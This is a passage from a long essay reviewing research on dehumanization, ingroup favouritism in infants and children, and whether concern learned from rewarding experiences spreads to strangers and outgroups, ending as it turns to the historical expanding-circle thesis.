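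In *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*, Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021) tested part of this argument. Participants first rated 60 traits, about half of them undesirable, for how strongly they distinguished humans from other species, robots or angels. They considered vices such as corruption and jealousy human. In seven further experiments on political opponents, immigrants and criminals, participants attributed desirable human traits more to insiders and undesirable human traits more to outsiders. They showed no general tendency to see outsiders as having fewer human traits. A study of how people decide on punishments reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*.

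Defenders of the theory replied quickly. In *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) argued that Over had attacked a straw man that they did not recognize as the theory. In *Commentary on Over (2021)*, Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021) also thought that she had exaggerated the theory's claims, but they welcomed some of the questions she raised.

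In *Dehumanization after all*, Vaes used the same 60 traits and asked British participants how typical each one was of British people and of immigrants, how human it was, and how positive it was. He then calculated, for each participant, how strongly a trait's typicality of each group was related to how human it seemed, controlling for how positive it was. The relationship was slightly stronger for British people than for immigrants. Dislike can't easily explain this result, because the participants viewed immigrants more positively than they viewed British people.

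However, the difference was small. In the study that compared humans with other species, the average correlation between a trait's typicality and its humanness was 0.08 for British people and −0.03 for immigrants. Vaes notes that correlations of this type tend to be small. The disagreement with Enock and colleagues may also arise partly because their experiments about immigrants included only right-wing participants. Even if Vaes is right, such a slight tendency seems unlikely to explain much about serious violence.

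### Evidence from people in conflicts

The blunter "ascent of man" scale is more closely related to support for violence. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) combined 120 studies that used this scale or similar measures, with 128,022 participants in total. Support for violence correlated at 0.35 with dehumanization and 0.16 with dislike. When the analysis included both, dehumanization still predicted support for violence, but dislike no longer did.

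That comparison favored dehumanization, as Landry and colleagues acknowledge, because most of the studies measured dislike by asking how cold people felt towards a group, which misses hatred. They surveyed 3,773 more people, most of them in countries at war or with a history of religious violence. This time they also asked about anger, disgust, contempt and hatred, and about whether people saw the group as immoral or stupid. Even after controlling for all of these, dehumanization predicted support for extreme violence in all seven samples, most weakly among Indian Hindus and most strongly among Ukrainians.

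Landry and colleagues also asked participants who had rated a group at 70 or less whether they meant the rating literally. The Palestinian participants did not receive this question because of a programming error.

| Participants | Group they rated | Rated it at 70 or less | Of these, meant it literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainians | Russians | 71% | 67% |
| Americans | Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists or paedophiles | 55% | 58% |
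| Jewish Israelis | Palestinians | 38% | 54% |
| Indian Hindus | Muslims | 20% | 56% |
| Russians | Ukrainians | 15% | 42% |
| Indian Muslims | Hindus | 13% | 56% |

The Israelis answered these surveys about a month after Hamas's attack of October 2023, and the Ukrainians answered them during the Russian invasion. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how people see outsiders in peacetime.

The answers count against Over's view that dehumanizing language is almost always a metaphor. But the literal option only required participants to believe "in some sense" that the group was less than human, and some explained their answer by saying that the group was evil, which Over thinks only humans can be. Many participants may have meant that the group fell below a moral standard for humanity, without doubting that its members could think and feel.

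An experiment with 753 Americans provides some evidence about cause and effect. About half read an article and watched a video about Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders or felt remorse for invading Ukraine. Afterwards, they dehumanized Russian soldiers less than the other participants did, and their support for Ukrainian war crimes against those soldiers, such as executing prisoners, was about 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale. In a statistical analysis, reduced dehumanization accounted for more of this difference than any measure of dislike did. However, the article and video also reduced every form of dislike, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of dehumanization.

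Landry and colleagues think that much of the dispute comes from researchers using one word for two processes. People who openly rate a group as less than human are more likely to support killing its members, including as punishment. People who overlook a group's thoughts and feelings may not want to hurt anyone, but they find it easier to accept harm that benefits them. The second process is closer to what Byrnes describes, and it probably affects many more outsiders. It can happen without war or propaganda, and a shopper who never thinks about the person who sewed his shirt may not notice it in himself.

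## What children show about the innate part

A shopper who never thinks about the person who sewed his shirt may have been born with a tendency to overlook outsiders or may have learned it. Psychologists study children, who have had less time to learn than adults, to find out which parts of narrow moral concern appear before much teaching.

A trait that appears early isn't necessarily innate, and neither "early" nor "innate" means the same as "default". A trait is innate if it develops without being learned, early if it appears at a young age, and the default if people end up with it when nobody sets out to change it. A toddler in Lyon understands French early but not innately, since she would have understood Korean if she had grown up in Seoul. Beards are innate but don't appear until the teens. Driving to work is the default in a town without buses, but it is neither innate nor early.

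### Helping a stranger at 18 months

Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested whether 18-month-olds would help adults they had never met. In one situation, an adult accidentally dropped things on the floor and couldn't reach them (*Baby's helping hands*, Max Planck Society). According to *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees* (2006), the children readily helped in various situations, although they got nothing for it at the time. Three young chimpanzees also helped, but less reliably.

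In a later experiment, reported in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello gave some children a material reward for helping, praised others and gave the rest nothing. The children who got the material reward were then less likely to keep helping than the others. This suggests that toddlers don't normally help in order to get things. But helping may itself produce a reward signal in the brain, so the result doesn't show that their help is unrewarded in Byrnes's sense.

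These experiments support the claim that people start helping strangers early in life. They don't show that toddlers care about strangers as much as about their parents, because they didn't compare the two. Picking something up also takes so little effort that a toddler might do it for a stranger even if their concern fell steeply with social distance.

The evidence that this helpfulness is innate is weaker. After further experiments with chimpanzees, Warneken and colleagues proposed that human altruism goes back to the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. But in Science News' *Ape Aid* (2007), the researchers accept that learning and experience play a part. By 18 months, a child has seen people hand each other things many times.

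### What infants expect group members to do

Infants can't describe what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look at an event, assuming that infants look longer when something surprises them. Jin and Baillargeon (2017), in *Infants possess an abstract expectation of ingroup support*, used this method with 17-month-olds. The infants watched unfamiliar women. Made-up labels identified the women as members of the same group, different groups, or neither. When one woman needed help, another either helped her or chose not to.

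When the two women belonged to the same group, infants looked longer if the second woman ignored the first instead of helping her. In the other conditions, they looked equally long whether she helped or not. Jin and Baillargeon conclude that infants expect people to help members of their own group but see helping anyone else as optional. The infants expected favouritism but showed no sign of expecting hostility between groups.

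Other experiments suggest that this expectation depends on the situation. Bownds (2018) quotes the abstract of one in which children aged one and a half and two and a half watched a puppet share out items. The children expected a fair division when there was an item for every puppet, but expected the puppet to put its own group first when there were too few. Infants also apparently don't treat every resemblance as a sign of a shared group. *When Are Similar Individuals a Group?* reports that 12-month-olds expected two people in the same unfamiliar outfit to favour each other, but not if one of them used the outfit for a practical purpose.

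By the age of two, children also seem to expect displays of loyalty. *Study finds 2-year-olds already expect ingroup loyalty to trump personal preferences* (Steimer, 2026) describes an experiment by Lin Bian and Renée Baillargeon in which a member of one group endorsed one toy, an outsider endorsed another, and a second member of the group secretly preferred the outsider's choice. Toddlers expected her to choose her group's toy while the outsider was there, but to choose the toy she liked once the outsider had left.

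The children in the experiments with made-up labels could not have learned about those groups beforehand, so they must have applied a more general rule. But they could have learned that rule by watching their families. Bian says it is unclear whether children are born with this understanding or develop it during their first two years. The looking-time experiments are therefore evidence that the understanding appears early, but they don't show whether it is innate.

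These findings also concern what children expect of others, which may differ from what children want. An adult can expect politicians to favour their own party without thinking they should, and a toddler may likewise expect favouritism without caring any less about outsiders.

### Do infants like those who harm outsiders?

In 2013, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues published a more disturbing result. They let infants aged 9 and 14 months choose between graham crackers and green beans. Two rabbit puppets then showed which food they liked, one agreeing with the infant and the other disagreeing. Each infant watched one of the rabbits drop a ball, which one dog puppet returned and another stole. The infant could then reach for either dog.

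All eight 14-month-olds who saw a rabbit that shared their taste reached for the dog that helped it, and all eight who saw a rabbit with the opposite taste reached for the thief that robbed it. Among 9-month-olds, 75% chose the helper of the similar rabbit and 81% chose the thief that robbed the dissimilar one.

A second experiment added a neutral puppet to test whether infants liked the thief, disliked the helper, or both. The 14-month-olds who had watched the dissimilar rabbit seemed to do both. Fifteen out of 16 preferred the thief to the neutral puppet, and 13 out of 16 preferred the neutral puppet to the helper. The 9-month-olds showed neither preference.

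The infants gave up nothing to harm the rabbit, so their choices don't count as out-group hostility, even though they look like an early form of out-group hate. Hamlin and colleagues also suggest that infants may have seen the thief as a potential friend who shared their dislike of the rabbit. The infants only needed to compare one rabbit with themselves, which doesn't require thinking about groups. Hamlin adds in the Association for Psychological Science's *Babies Prefer Individuals Who Harm Those That Aren’t Like Them* that even if such biases are basic, xenophobia and conflict between groups are not inevitable.

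The result may also be unreliable. It builds on a 2007 experiment by Hamlin and colleagues, in which infants preferred a character who helped another climb a hill to one who got in the way. ManyBabies, a collaboration of infant laboratories, repeated the hill experiment with hundreds of infants in dozens of laboratories and did not find this preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) made a smaller attempt, reported in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, with detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. Sixteen of their 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance.

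The dispute is still open. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, acknowledge these failures but point to meta-analyses that still find an overall preference for helpful characters. In their first experiment, which used the dropped ball, 11-month-olds looked more at the helper than at the thief. But the evidence for a preference was mixed when a puppet behaved the same way four times and then differently once, and infants showed no preference when the different act came first. If 11-month-olds lose track so easily, it is surprising that 9-month-olds could combine their own taste, a rabbit's taste and the behaviour of two dogs.

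The ManyBabies result directly undermines the 2007 finding. It also casts doubt on the 2013 finding, which likewise used reaching as its measure and assumed that infants judge characters by how they treat others. The 2013 samples were small, and in the second experiment the researchers excluded 28 of the 14-month-olds they tested, mostly for fussing or not choosing. But ManyBabies did not test whether infants' choices depend on the victim's similarity to them, so it can't show that the 2013 finding is false.

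It has little bearing on the findings about toddlers helping strangers, because those studies observed the children's own behavior. It also doesn't directly affect the experiments on group expectations, which measure surprise rather than liking. Those experiments need their own replications by independent laboratories, especially since Baillargeon is an author of both the study of 17-month-olds and the one on loyalty. For now, the evidence that infants like those who harm dissimilar others tentatively supports the claim that this bias appears early, but gives very little support to the claim that it is innate.

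### Sharing between the ages of 3 and 19

Older children can play the same kinds of games as adults, so researchers can measure whether they give something up for their own group. *Does parochial cooperation exist in childhood and adolescence?* (Lazić, Purić and Krstić, 2021) combined 20 studies with 5,268 participants aged 3 to 19 in 12 countries. Participants cooperated more with their own group (d = 0.22, 95% CI 0.07 to 0.38). At that effect size, a randomly chosen decision about an insider would be more generous than one about an outsider roughly 56% of the time, compared with 59% in the adult meta-analysis.

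The size of the bias did not vary with age and was about the same for real groups and groups the experimenters had created. This supports the claim that modest favouritism is a default, since it appears in children from several countries without experimenters trying to produce it. It also suggests that favouritism starts early, although even 3-year-olds have had time to learn it.

The absence of an age effect is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the studies grouped together children of very different ages, which could hide a change. Lazić and colleagues ask researchers to use narrower age groups. *Does the Friendship Matter?* (Butovskaya, Burkova and Karelin, 2020) cites earlier work by Ernst Fehr and colleagues in which parochialism rose significantly in the teenage years, while spitefulness fell.

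Children showed more favouritism in dictator-type games, where the recipient can't affect what the giver earns, than in social dilemmas. Adults show the opposite pattern, so expected reciprocity seems to explain children's favouritism less well than adults'.

People can favour someone close to them without refusing everyone else. Butovskaya and colleagues asked about 350 Tanzanians aged 8 to 19 to divide sweets with an imagined friend and then with an imagined stranger of their own age. When they could keep two sweets or give one or both away, about 10% gave a friend nothing and 17% gave a stranger nothing. When they could give a sweet without losing one themselves, 5% refused a friend and 16% refused a stranger. Those who described themselves as more helpful to relatives were also more likely to share with strangers. But the questions about the friend always came first, and this order could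 explain some of the difference.

Children's communities seem to influence them more as they get older. In research described by Duke University, children in five societies played four games about sharing, returning favours, forgiving mistakes and telling the truth. Younger children in all five tended to put their own interests first. Between the ages of about 8 and 13, children's behaviour became more like that of their community. The games did not compare insiders with outsiders, but the results suggest that children could learn a local norm about whom to help in the same way.

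### Learning to put humans first

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) found that young children care more about animals than adults do, the opposite of what we would expect if people started with narrow concern and only later widened it. They asked 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults to imagine two sinking boats, only one of which they could save. The boats carried different numbers of people, dogs or pigs.

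Many children valued a dog's life as much as a person's, and 71% chose to save 100 dogs over one person. Most also chose ten pigs over one person. Most adults chose to save one person even over 100 dogs or pigs. Children might simply like animals more without thinking that animals matter more, so in a second study participants judged what "Mr. X", a man who always does the right thing, would do. Children again put humans first less often than adults did.

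The British Psychological Society reports that children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent each species was and how much it could feel. This suggests that children do realise how much more intelligent people are than dogs.

In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested whether children care less about species or less about intelligence than adults do. They told American and Spanish participants about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so. Children were generally less likely than adults to save a person over a monkey, even when the two were equally clever. American children also showed no clear preference for clever individuals over less clever ones of the same species, whereas American adults preferred the clever ones. Children therefore seem to put less weight on species itself, though they may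 also care less about intelligence.

As children grow older, they may come to care about more kinds of beings while giving animals less weight relative to people. Wilks and colleagues cite a 2018 study of children aged 4 to 10 in which older children cared about a broader range of beings. According to Caviola and colleagues, research by the team behind that study also found that 5-year-olds typically placed more animals at the centre of their moral circle, while 10-year-olds placed more humans there and moved animals towards the edge.

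People's sense of duty may narrow in a similar way. Julia Marshall and colleagues reported in 2020 and 2022 that younger children distinguish less between duties to strangers and duties to family than older people do. This seems to conflict with the finding that 17-month-olds regard help outside the group as optional. But the infants may have been predicting what people would do, whereas the children in Marshall's studies were judging what people ought to do.

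Adults in the societies studied therefore seem to put humans far above animals by default, but this tendency does not appear early in childhood. Wilks and colleagues think that children learn it from those around them, perhaps as they discover how people use animals. This is plausible, but comparing children with adults can't separate teaching from other effects of growing up. The comparison also doesn't show that young children's concern for animals is innate, since a 5-year-old who saves the dog may have learned to do so from pets and picture books.

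A child who would save ten dogs rather than one person may still give more sweets to members of her own group, so the breadth of her concern can't be a single quantity that starts small or large. People may be innately ready to sort others into groups and expect loyalty within them, but learn from experience which groups matter and how much outsiders count. That would fit Byrnes's proposal of an innate friend-or-enemy setting that changes with experience, but none of these studies can establish it.

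Comparing children with different upbringings would better test how much they learn to narrow their moral concern. The Association for Psychological Science reports a suggestion that farm children, who see people use animals for practical purposes, might start putting humans first at a younger age. Wilks and colleagues suspect that the bias would be less widespread where vegetarianism is common and adolescents have more positive contact with animals.

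## Whether concern learned from reward spreads to new people

In Byrnes's account, what a boy learns from having fun with his brother depends on which concept gets the credit for the reward. That concept might be "my brother", "a child from our street" or "someone who is enjoying himself". If it is "my brother", the boy comes to care about one person, but if it is "someone who is enjoying himself", he might come to care about foreigners as well.

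The general principle does not determine which concept people come to associate with the reward, so researchers have to test this. They give adults a short series of rewarding experiences with someone, then check whether the adults treat anyone else better.

### The same person in new situations

Learned concern spreads the least when it extends only to the same person in a different situation. Zhang and Hackel (2025), in *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, tested for this kind of spread in four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. Wachtel describes the procedure in *How the Brain Learns to Care*, written for the University of Southern California, where both researchers work. Participants watched a cartoon character go through ordinary ups and downs, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the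 screen rose or fell, which meant a gain or loss for the participant. The character's happiness predicted gains for some participants and losses for others.

Participants who had been rewarded when the cartoon character was happy later reported more empathy for it in new scenes, even without rewards. In the last experiment, they chose gift cards for the character, and choosing the card it would like sometimes meant losing points. In those cases, they were more likely than other participants to choose that card, or they hesitated longer before refusing. The character was fictional, so their choices didn't benefit a real person.

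The new scenes help to show what participants had learned. If they had only learned to like a particular smile, a scene without it should have left them indifferent. Zhang and Hackel argue that people can attach reward directly to another's state of mind, so that the thought "he is happy" feels good whatever prompts it. In Byrnes's proposal, an innate circuit supplies the reward for a friend's happiness, but in this study a financial interest in someone's happiness was enough to produce something like sympathy.

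The participants who gained when the character was unhappy may have learned to care less, which could explain part of the difference between the groups. All the tests Wachtel describes involved the character from the training, so they can't show whether people had learned to value this character's happiness or happiness in general.

### From one outsider to another

Grit Hein, who led the study of football fans watching each other in pain, has tested whether concern spreads from one member of a group to another. In *How learning shapes the empathic brain* (2016), Hein, Engelmann and colleagues first scanned the brains of 40 young Swiss men as they watched a Swiss man and a man from Switzerland's large Balkan minority receive painful shocks. The anterior insula responded more strongly to the Swiss man's pain, which is the usual bias toward the in-group.

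Each participant then expected 20 shocks himself. Before each one, another man could give up five francs to cancel it, and he did so 15 times. This helper had a typical Balkan name for some participants and a typical Swiss name for others. Afterwards, participants watched two new men receive shocks, one from each group.

Participants with a Balkan helper now responded more strongly to the pain of the new Balkan man, although he had never helped them. Participants with a Swiss helper received the same amount of help from a member of their own group, but their bias against outsiders showed no detectable change.

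Hein and colleagues explain this with a standard model of learning, in which people learn from the difference between what they expected and what happened:

δ = α(λ − V)

V is how well the participant expects the helper to treat him, and λ is how well the helper actually treats him. The learning rate α, set at 0.3, determines how much V changes in response to the difference between them, and δ is that change. Each man's starting V came from his first impressions of the group, on a scale from 6 to 54. Help counted as 54 and a refusal as 6.

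Suppose one participant starts with a V of 24 for a Balkan helper, and another starts with a V of 36 for a Swiss helper. The first act of help raises V by 0.3 × (54 − 24) = 9 for the Balkan helper, but by only 5.4 for the Swiss one. A second act adds 6.3 for the Balkan helper, because it is less surprising. If both helpers help three-quarters of the time, V drifts towards 0.75 × 54 + 0.25 × 6 = 42 for each, so it rises more in total for the Balkan helper, with most of the rise coming early.

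The brain data fit this model. Men with a stronger surprise signal in the insula showed a larger change in their later response to a Balkan person's pain, and the signal from the first five trials predicted this change best. Hein and colleagues write that it explained 62.5% of the variation between participants, but the regression coefficient they report (0.63) implies about 40%. They also suggest that two helpful acts may be enough to change someone's response, though they advise caution about the exact number.

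The sample was small, with 20 men in the Balkan-helper group and 18 in the Swiss-helper group after the study lost two participants to technical problems. The study measured a brain response shortly after the help and did not ask participants to give anything up for the new Balkan man. Activity in this region predicted helping in the football study, so more generous behaviour is plausible but would need to be tested directly.

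### Muslim teammates in northern Iraq

Salma Mousa measured people's behaviour over months instead of minutes. In 2014 the Islamic State drove around 100,000 Christians out of their homes in northern Iraq, many of whom believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. For *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Mousa organised two-month football leagues for displaced Christians. She gave each amateur Christian team three extra players and chose at random whether they would be fellow Christians or Muslims who had also fled the Islamic State.

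The leagues came close to meeting the conditions of the contact hypothesis, under which contact reduces prejudice when people from different groups meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate, and have the support of their authorities. Teammates had to cooperate to win, and local Christian leaders endorsed the project.

Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely than the other players to say they wouldn't mind joining a mixed team next season. They were 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim to win a sportsmanship prize. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims at least once a week.

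Mousa also looked for changes away from football. She gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes' drive away, and invited players and their families to a dinner with Muslims. She also let them give their $1 survey payment either to a Christian organisation or to one that helped people of both religions. Having Muslim teammates had no detectable effect on any of these choices. It also didn't make players more comfortable with Muslim neighbours or less inclined to blame Muslim civilians for what Christians had suffered.

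A small study can miss a real effect, so Mousa also directly compared the effects on behaviour within and outside football. In an exploratory analysis, the effect within football was larger by at least about 30 percentage points.

The players' goodwill spread beyond their own teammates to other Muslims, mostly ones they met through football. The rules required players to vote for someone on another team, and 15% of the mixed teams went on to recruit Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood.

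The effect may have stopped there partly because driving to Mosul takes time and fuel and may be frightening, while voting takes almost no effort. A modest increase in concern for all Muslims could change votes without persuading anyone to make the trip.

The comparison may also understate the effect of contact, because players on all-Christian teams still met Muslims as opponents. Mousa ran another league with no Muslims, and its players behaved somewhat worse towards Muslim strangers than players in the experimental leagues did. But she did not assign players to that league at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

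The exception was Christians on mixed teams that reached the final, who became more tolerant towards Muslim strangers. Success on an all-Christian team made little difference. If this is right, a good enough experience can extend concern beyond the setting where someone learned it, as Hein and colleagues' model would predict for a large and pleasant surprise. However, this was another exploratory analysis, and only a few teams can reach a final.

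A field experiment by Matt Lowe (2021) helps to separate the effects of contact from those of cooperation. Lowe assigned men from different castes in India to cricket teams. Playing alongside men of other castes improved relations with them, but playing against them worsened relations. Mousa found no such harm from competition, and matches between mixed and all-Christian teams produced no more yellow and red cards than other matches. Still, Lowe's result suggests that it matters whether another person's success helps or harms oneself, much as it did for the people watching the cartoon character.

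Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren (2018) placed young Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria in computer classes, some mixed and some with only one religion. Men from the mixed classes were no less prejudiced afterwards, but they discriminated less in games with money, partly because men in the single-religion classes came to discriminate more. Mixing may therefore have done as much to keep bias from growing as to spread any goodwill. In Iraq, Mousa found no sign that players on all-Christian teams became more prejudiced.

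### From repeated games to anonymous strangers

David Rand and his colleagues have tested whether rewarded cooperation makes people more generous even towards an anonymous stranger who, as far as they know, shares no name, team or religion with their earlier partners.

In *Habits of Virtue* (Peysakhovich and Rand, 2016), 96 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas at a Harvard laboratory. In each round, the two players earned 4 points each if they both cooperated and 1 each if they both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 5 or 6 points, depending on the version of the game, and the cooperator earned nothing.

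The two versions also differed in how long players stayed together. After each round, the chance of another round with the same partner was 7/8 in one version and 1/8 in the other. The table shows what a player could expect to earn with a partner who cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move.

| | Long games | Short games |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of rounds | 8 | 1.14 |
| Earnings from always cooperating | 32 | 4.6 |
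| Earnings from always defecting | 12 | 6.1 |

Cooperating earns more points in the long games because a defector gains one extra point and then loses three in every remaining round. In the short games there is seldom a next round, so defecting earns more. Players learned this, and by the end most people in the long games were cooperating while most in the short games were defecting.

Everyone then played several one-round games that offered no reward for generosity. In the dictator game, people from the long games gave away 22.7% of their money, compared with 9.5% for people from the short games. Greater wealth from the long games does not explain the difference, because the researchers had adjusted the starting amounts and people from the long games had slightly less money by then.

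Recipients in that experiment had also played the earlier games, so givers might have been repaying or punishing people they thought of as typical players. To rule this out, Peysakhovich and Rand ran another experiment online with 237 Americans, who knew that the recipient had not played the earlier games. People from the long games gave 27.4%, compared with 16.5% for people from the short games.

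These experiments are good evidence that experience with one set of people changes behaviour towards others. But nobody in them skipped the first stage, so it isn't clear whether the long games made people more generous or the short ones made them meaner.

In the long games, players earned more by cooperating because their partners could retaliate. Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017), in *From good institutions to good norms*, asked whether enforcement from above has the same effect. In their study, 516 Americans played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three. In each round, players chose how many of their 140 points to contribute to a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.2 or 1.5 and divided equally. Each contributed point therefore returned only 0.4 or 0.5 points to the contributor.

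In some groups, each player had a 5 to 20% chance of being inspected and fined 1.5 points for every point held back. Even at 20%, the fine averaged only 0.3 points for each point held back, while holding back a point saved at least 0.5, so a purely selfish player would have taken the risk. But average contributions rose from 46% without inspections to about 83% with them, and a 5% chance of inspection worked as well as a 20% chance.

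Players then divided money with someone new. Those from groups with inspections gave 32.4%, and those from groups without them gave 25.3%. The difference was clear when players did this right after the group game (36.8% against 25.2%). When a game about punishing selfish people came in between, the difference was smaller (28.1% against 25.5%) and could easily be chance. Stagnaro and colleagues could not establish that the order mattered, but if one short game can wipe out the effect, it may not be a lasting change in what people care about.

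Outside the laboratory, in two surveys of 707 and 1,705 Americans, people with more confidence in the police and the courts gave slightly more to a stranger, but this confidence explained less than 1% of the variation in giving.

Receiving a single kindness has less consistent effects on how people treat strangers. In *Do good actions inspire good actions in others?*, Capraro and Marcelletti (2014) gave some people money from another person's good deed, and others the same amount from the experimenters. In four comparisons with 572 people, the good deed never significantly increased cooperation or altruism towards a third person. But Lab Manager reports an experiment in which people received a small gift from either another participant or the laboratory, and then divided $100 with a stranger. Those whose gift came from another participant gave $48.02 on average, while those whose gift came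 from the laboratory gave $41.20. Perhaps a gift feels more like kindness than money in a game.

### Did people learn to care or only to give?

Someone can give money to a stranger without caring about him. Rand's own explanation of these experiments, the social heuristics hypothesis, is based mostly on habit. Cooperation usually benefits people in daily life because they meet again and talk about each other, so they come to cooperate automatically. They then do the same in a laboratory game where it doesn't benefit them, unless they stop to think.

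Peysakhovich and Rand tested this with three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. The 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong were clearly more generous after the long games than after the short ones. Among the 31 who got them all right, the kind of game made no significant difference. If the long games had made people value strangers' welfare more, the effect should also have appeared in people who stop to reflect, so this result suggests habit. But 31 people is a small sample, and Peysakhovich and Rand think the games changed people's sense of how one ought to behave.

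They support this with a second experiment, in which people from the long games were also more willing to pay to punish someone who had been selfish towards a third person. A habit of giving would not obviously lead to that. But Stagnaro and colleagues found that enforced cooperation had no direct effect on such punishment. Being made to cooperate may teach people to cooperate without convincing them that others should too.

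The evidence that cooperation is automatic is disputed. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* describes several experiments that failed to replicate one of Rand's main findings. Rand and his colleagues had also noticed the effect disappearing. They suggested that online participants had become used to these games, and in a 2013 survey the typical worker on one platform had already taken part in ten of them. The effect would be expected to disappear if habits adjust to experience, but also if the original finding was a fluke.

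*Rethinking spontaneous giving* raises a problem that applies to all learned behaviour. People have to recognise that two settings are alike before they can apply a habit from one in the other, and this may take some effort. How far a habit spreads would then depend on which situations a person sees as alike. A player in Iraq may have seen another match with Muslims as the same kind of situation, but not a restaurant in Mosul.

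### When generosity goes unrewarded

If people are generous because generosity has usually paid, they should become less generous as they gain experience in a setting where it doesn't pay. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018), in *Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation*, brought people to the laboratory twice to do the same tasks. Participants shared money with anonymous strangers and then decided in private how much of their earnings to give to charity. In *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?*, McAuliffe explains that nobody thanked them for being generous or got angry with them for being stingy.

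At the second session, people shared and donated less, but they cooperated as much as before in tasks where cooperating could benefit them. This makes boredom or general disillusionment with experiments a less likely explanation for the drop.

The result fits Byrnes's claim that unrewarded wants fade, but McAuliffe acknowledges that participants may instead have thought harder the second time, without losing any habit. Some people kept giving at the second session, and he does not know whether they valued generosity more or were just slower to learn.

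An older study, *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games*, found a steeper fall. Its 129 economics students gave much less in a dictator game at the end of their first year than they had seven months earlier. The fall is hard to attribute to any one cause, because the students had also got to know each other and studied economics during the year.

However, learned cooperation can outlast the rewards that encouraged it. In *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, Lefebvre and Stenger (2020) temporarily rewarded or punished people in a public goods game. After the incentives ended, contributions did not immediately fall to the level of groups that had never had incentives. The effects of rewards lasted longer than those of sanctions, although fines produced the highest contributions while they were in place. If these results apply to classrooms,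 a teacher who wants lasting cooperation might do better with praise than with detention.

Concern for distant people is especially likely to fade in this way. The man with a hundred dollars gets thanks from his brother every winter, but if he sends the money abroad, he may never hear what became of it. Even if rewarding experiences once made him care equally about both, his concern for the foreigner would be reinforced less often. A person's concern could therefore become narrow even if it was broad when first learned.

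### From one out-group to another

The furthest transfer researchers have studied is to groups that had no part in the experience. For example, someone who makes friends with immigrants might also become less prejudiced against gay or homeless people. Thomas Pettigrew (2009) called this the secondary transfer effect and found signs of it in German surveys. It seemed mostly limited to groups whose stereotypes or social standing are similar to the first group's.

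This pattern would make sense if the brain credits a broad concept such as "people others look down on". But these surveys are weaker evidence than the experiments above. People who are already tolerant may be more willing to befriend immigrants and also think better of every other minority. Following the same people over time helps, but it can't rule out that something else in their lives changed both their friendships and their attitudes. Surveys also record what people say about a group, and in Iraq and Nigeria attitudes and behaviour did not change together.

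### How well "narrow by default" describes the results

People can come to care about more than the individuals who rewarded them, so concern is not "narrow by default" in the sense of being limited to those individuals. A Balkan man's help changed how participants responded to another Balkan man's pain, and Iraqi players voted for Muslims on other teams. In both cases people seem to have learned something about a group from a few of its members, much as they do from bad experiences.

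The results suggest that learned concern tends not to spread beyond what seems familiar. It spread when the new person shared a conspicuous label or setting with the old one, and it spread best after experiences in which the other person's actions or success benefited the learner. It was hard to detect when the new situation was different or when helping demanded a lot. But these conditions occurred together, so their effects are hard to separate. The experiments that found transfer to new people mostly used measures that demanded little of participants, such as a vote, a brain scan or a small sum of money, soon after the learning. Mousa's test of whether participants would travel to Mosul was harder in almost every respect, so we can't tell whether it failed to find transfer because of the distance, the demands on participants or the time that had passed.

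Narrow learning is also different from learning that is too weak to overcome what someone already believes. For the players in Iraq, two months of football had to outweigh the loss of their homes. They may have learned to be wary of a few Muslims and then applied that wariness to strangers, in which case broad generalisation produced narrow concern. Adults always bring such a history to an experiment, so it is difficult to tell whether their concern is narrow because of how people learn or because of what has happened to them.

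A version of the cartoon experiment could avoid part of this problem, because nobody has a history with an invented character. Researchers could reward participants when one character is happy, then measure how much they would give up for a second character from the same invented group and for a third from a rival group. If participants valued the happiness of all three, they would have learned to care about happiness in general. If they were less generous to the second character than to the first, and least generous to the third, even though no character had harmed them, that would be much better evidence that the learning itself is narrow.

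## How far moral circles have widened, and by what means

In the experiments so far, people had at most a few months to learn to care about someone new, but many writers think that societies have widened their concern a great deal over centuries. The essayist Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, quotes the classic statement of this view, which the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky published in 1869. Lecky wrote that people's benevolence starts with their own family and widens in stages to their class, their country, groups of countries and the whole human race, until it also affects how they treat animals.

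Charles Darwin suggested a mechanism two years later in *The Descent of Man*. As tribes merged into larger communities, each person would see by simple reasoning that he ought to extend his sympathies to his whole nation, including people he would never meet. After that, only an artificial barrier would keep him from sympathising with people of every nation and race. Darwin thought sympathy for animals was among the last to develop. The philosopher Peter Singer developed the argument in his 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*, which gave the thesis its usual name.

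### Slaves, enemies and animals

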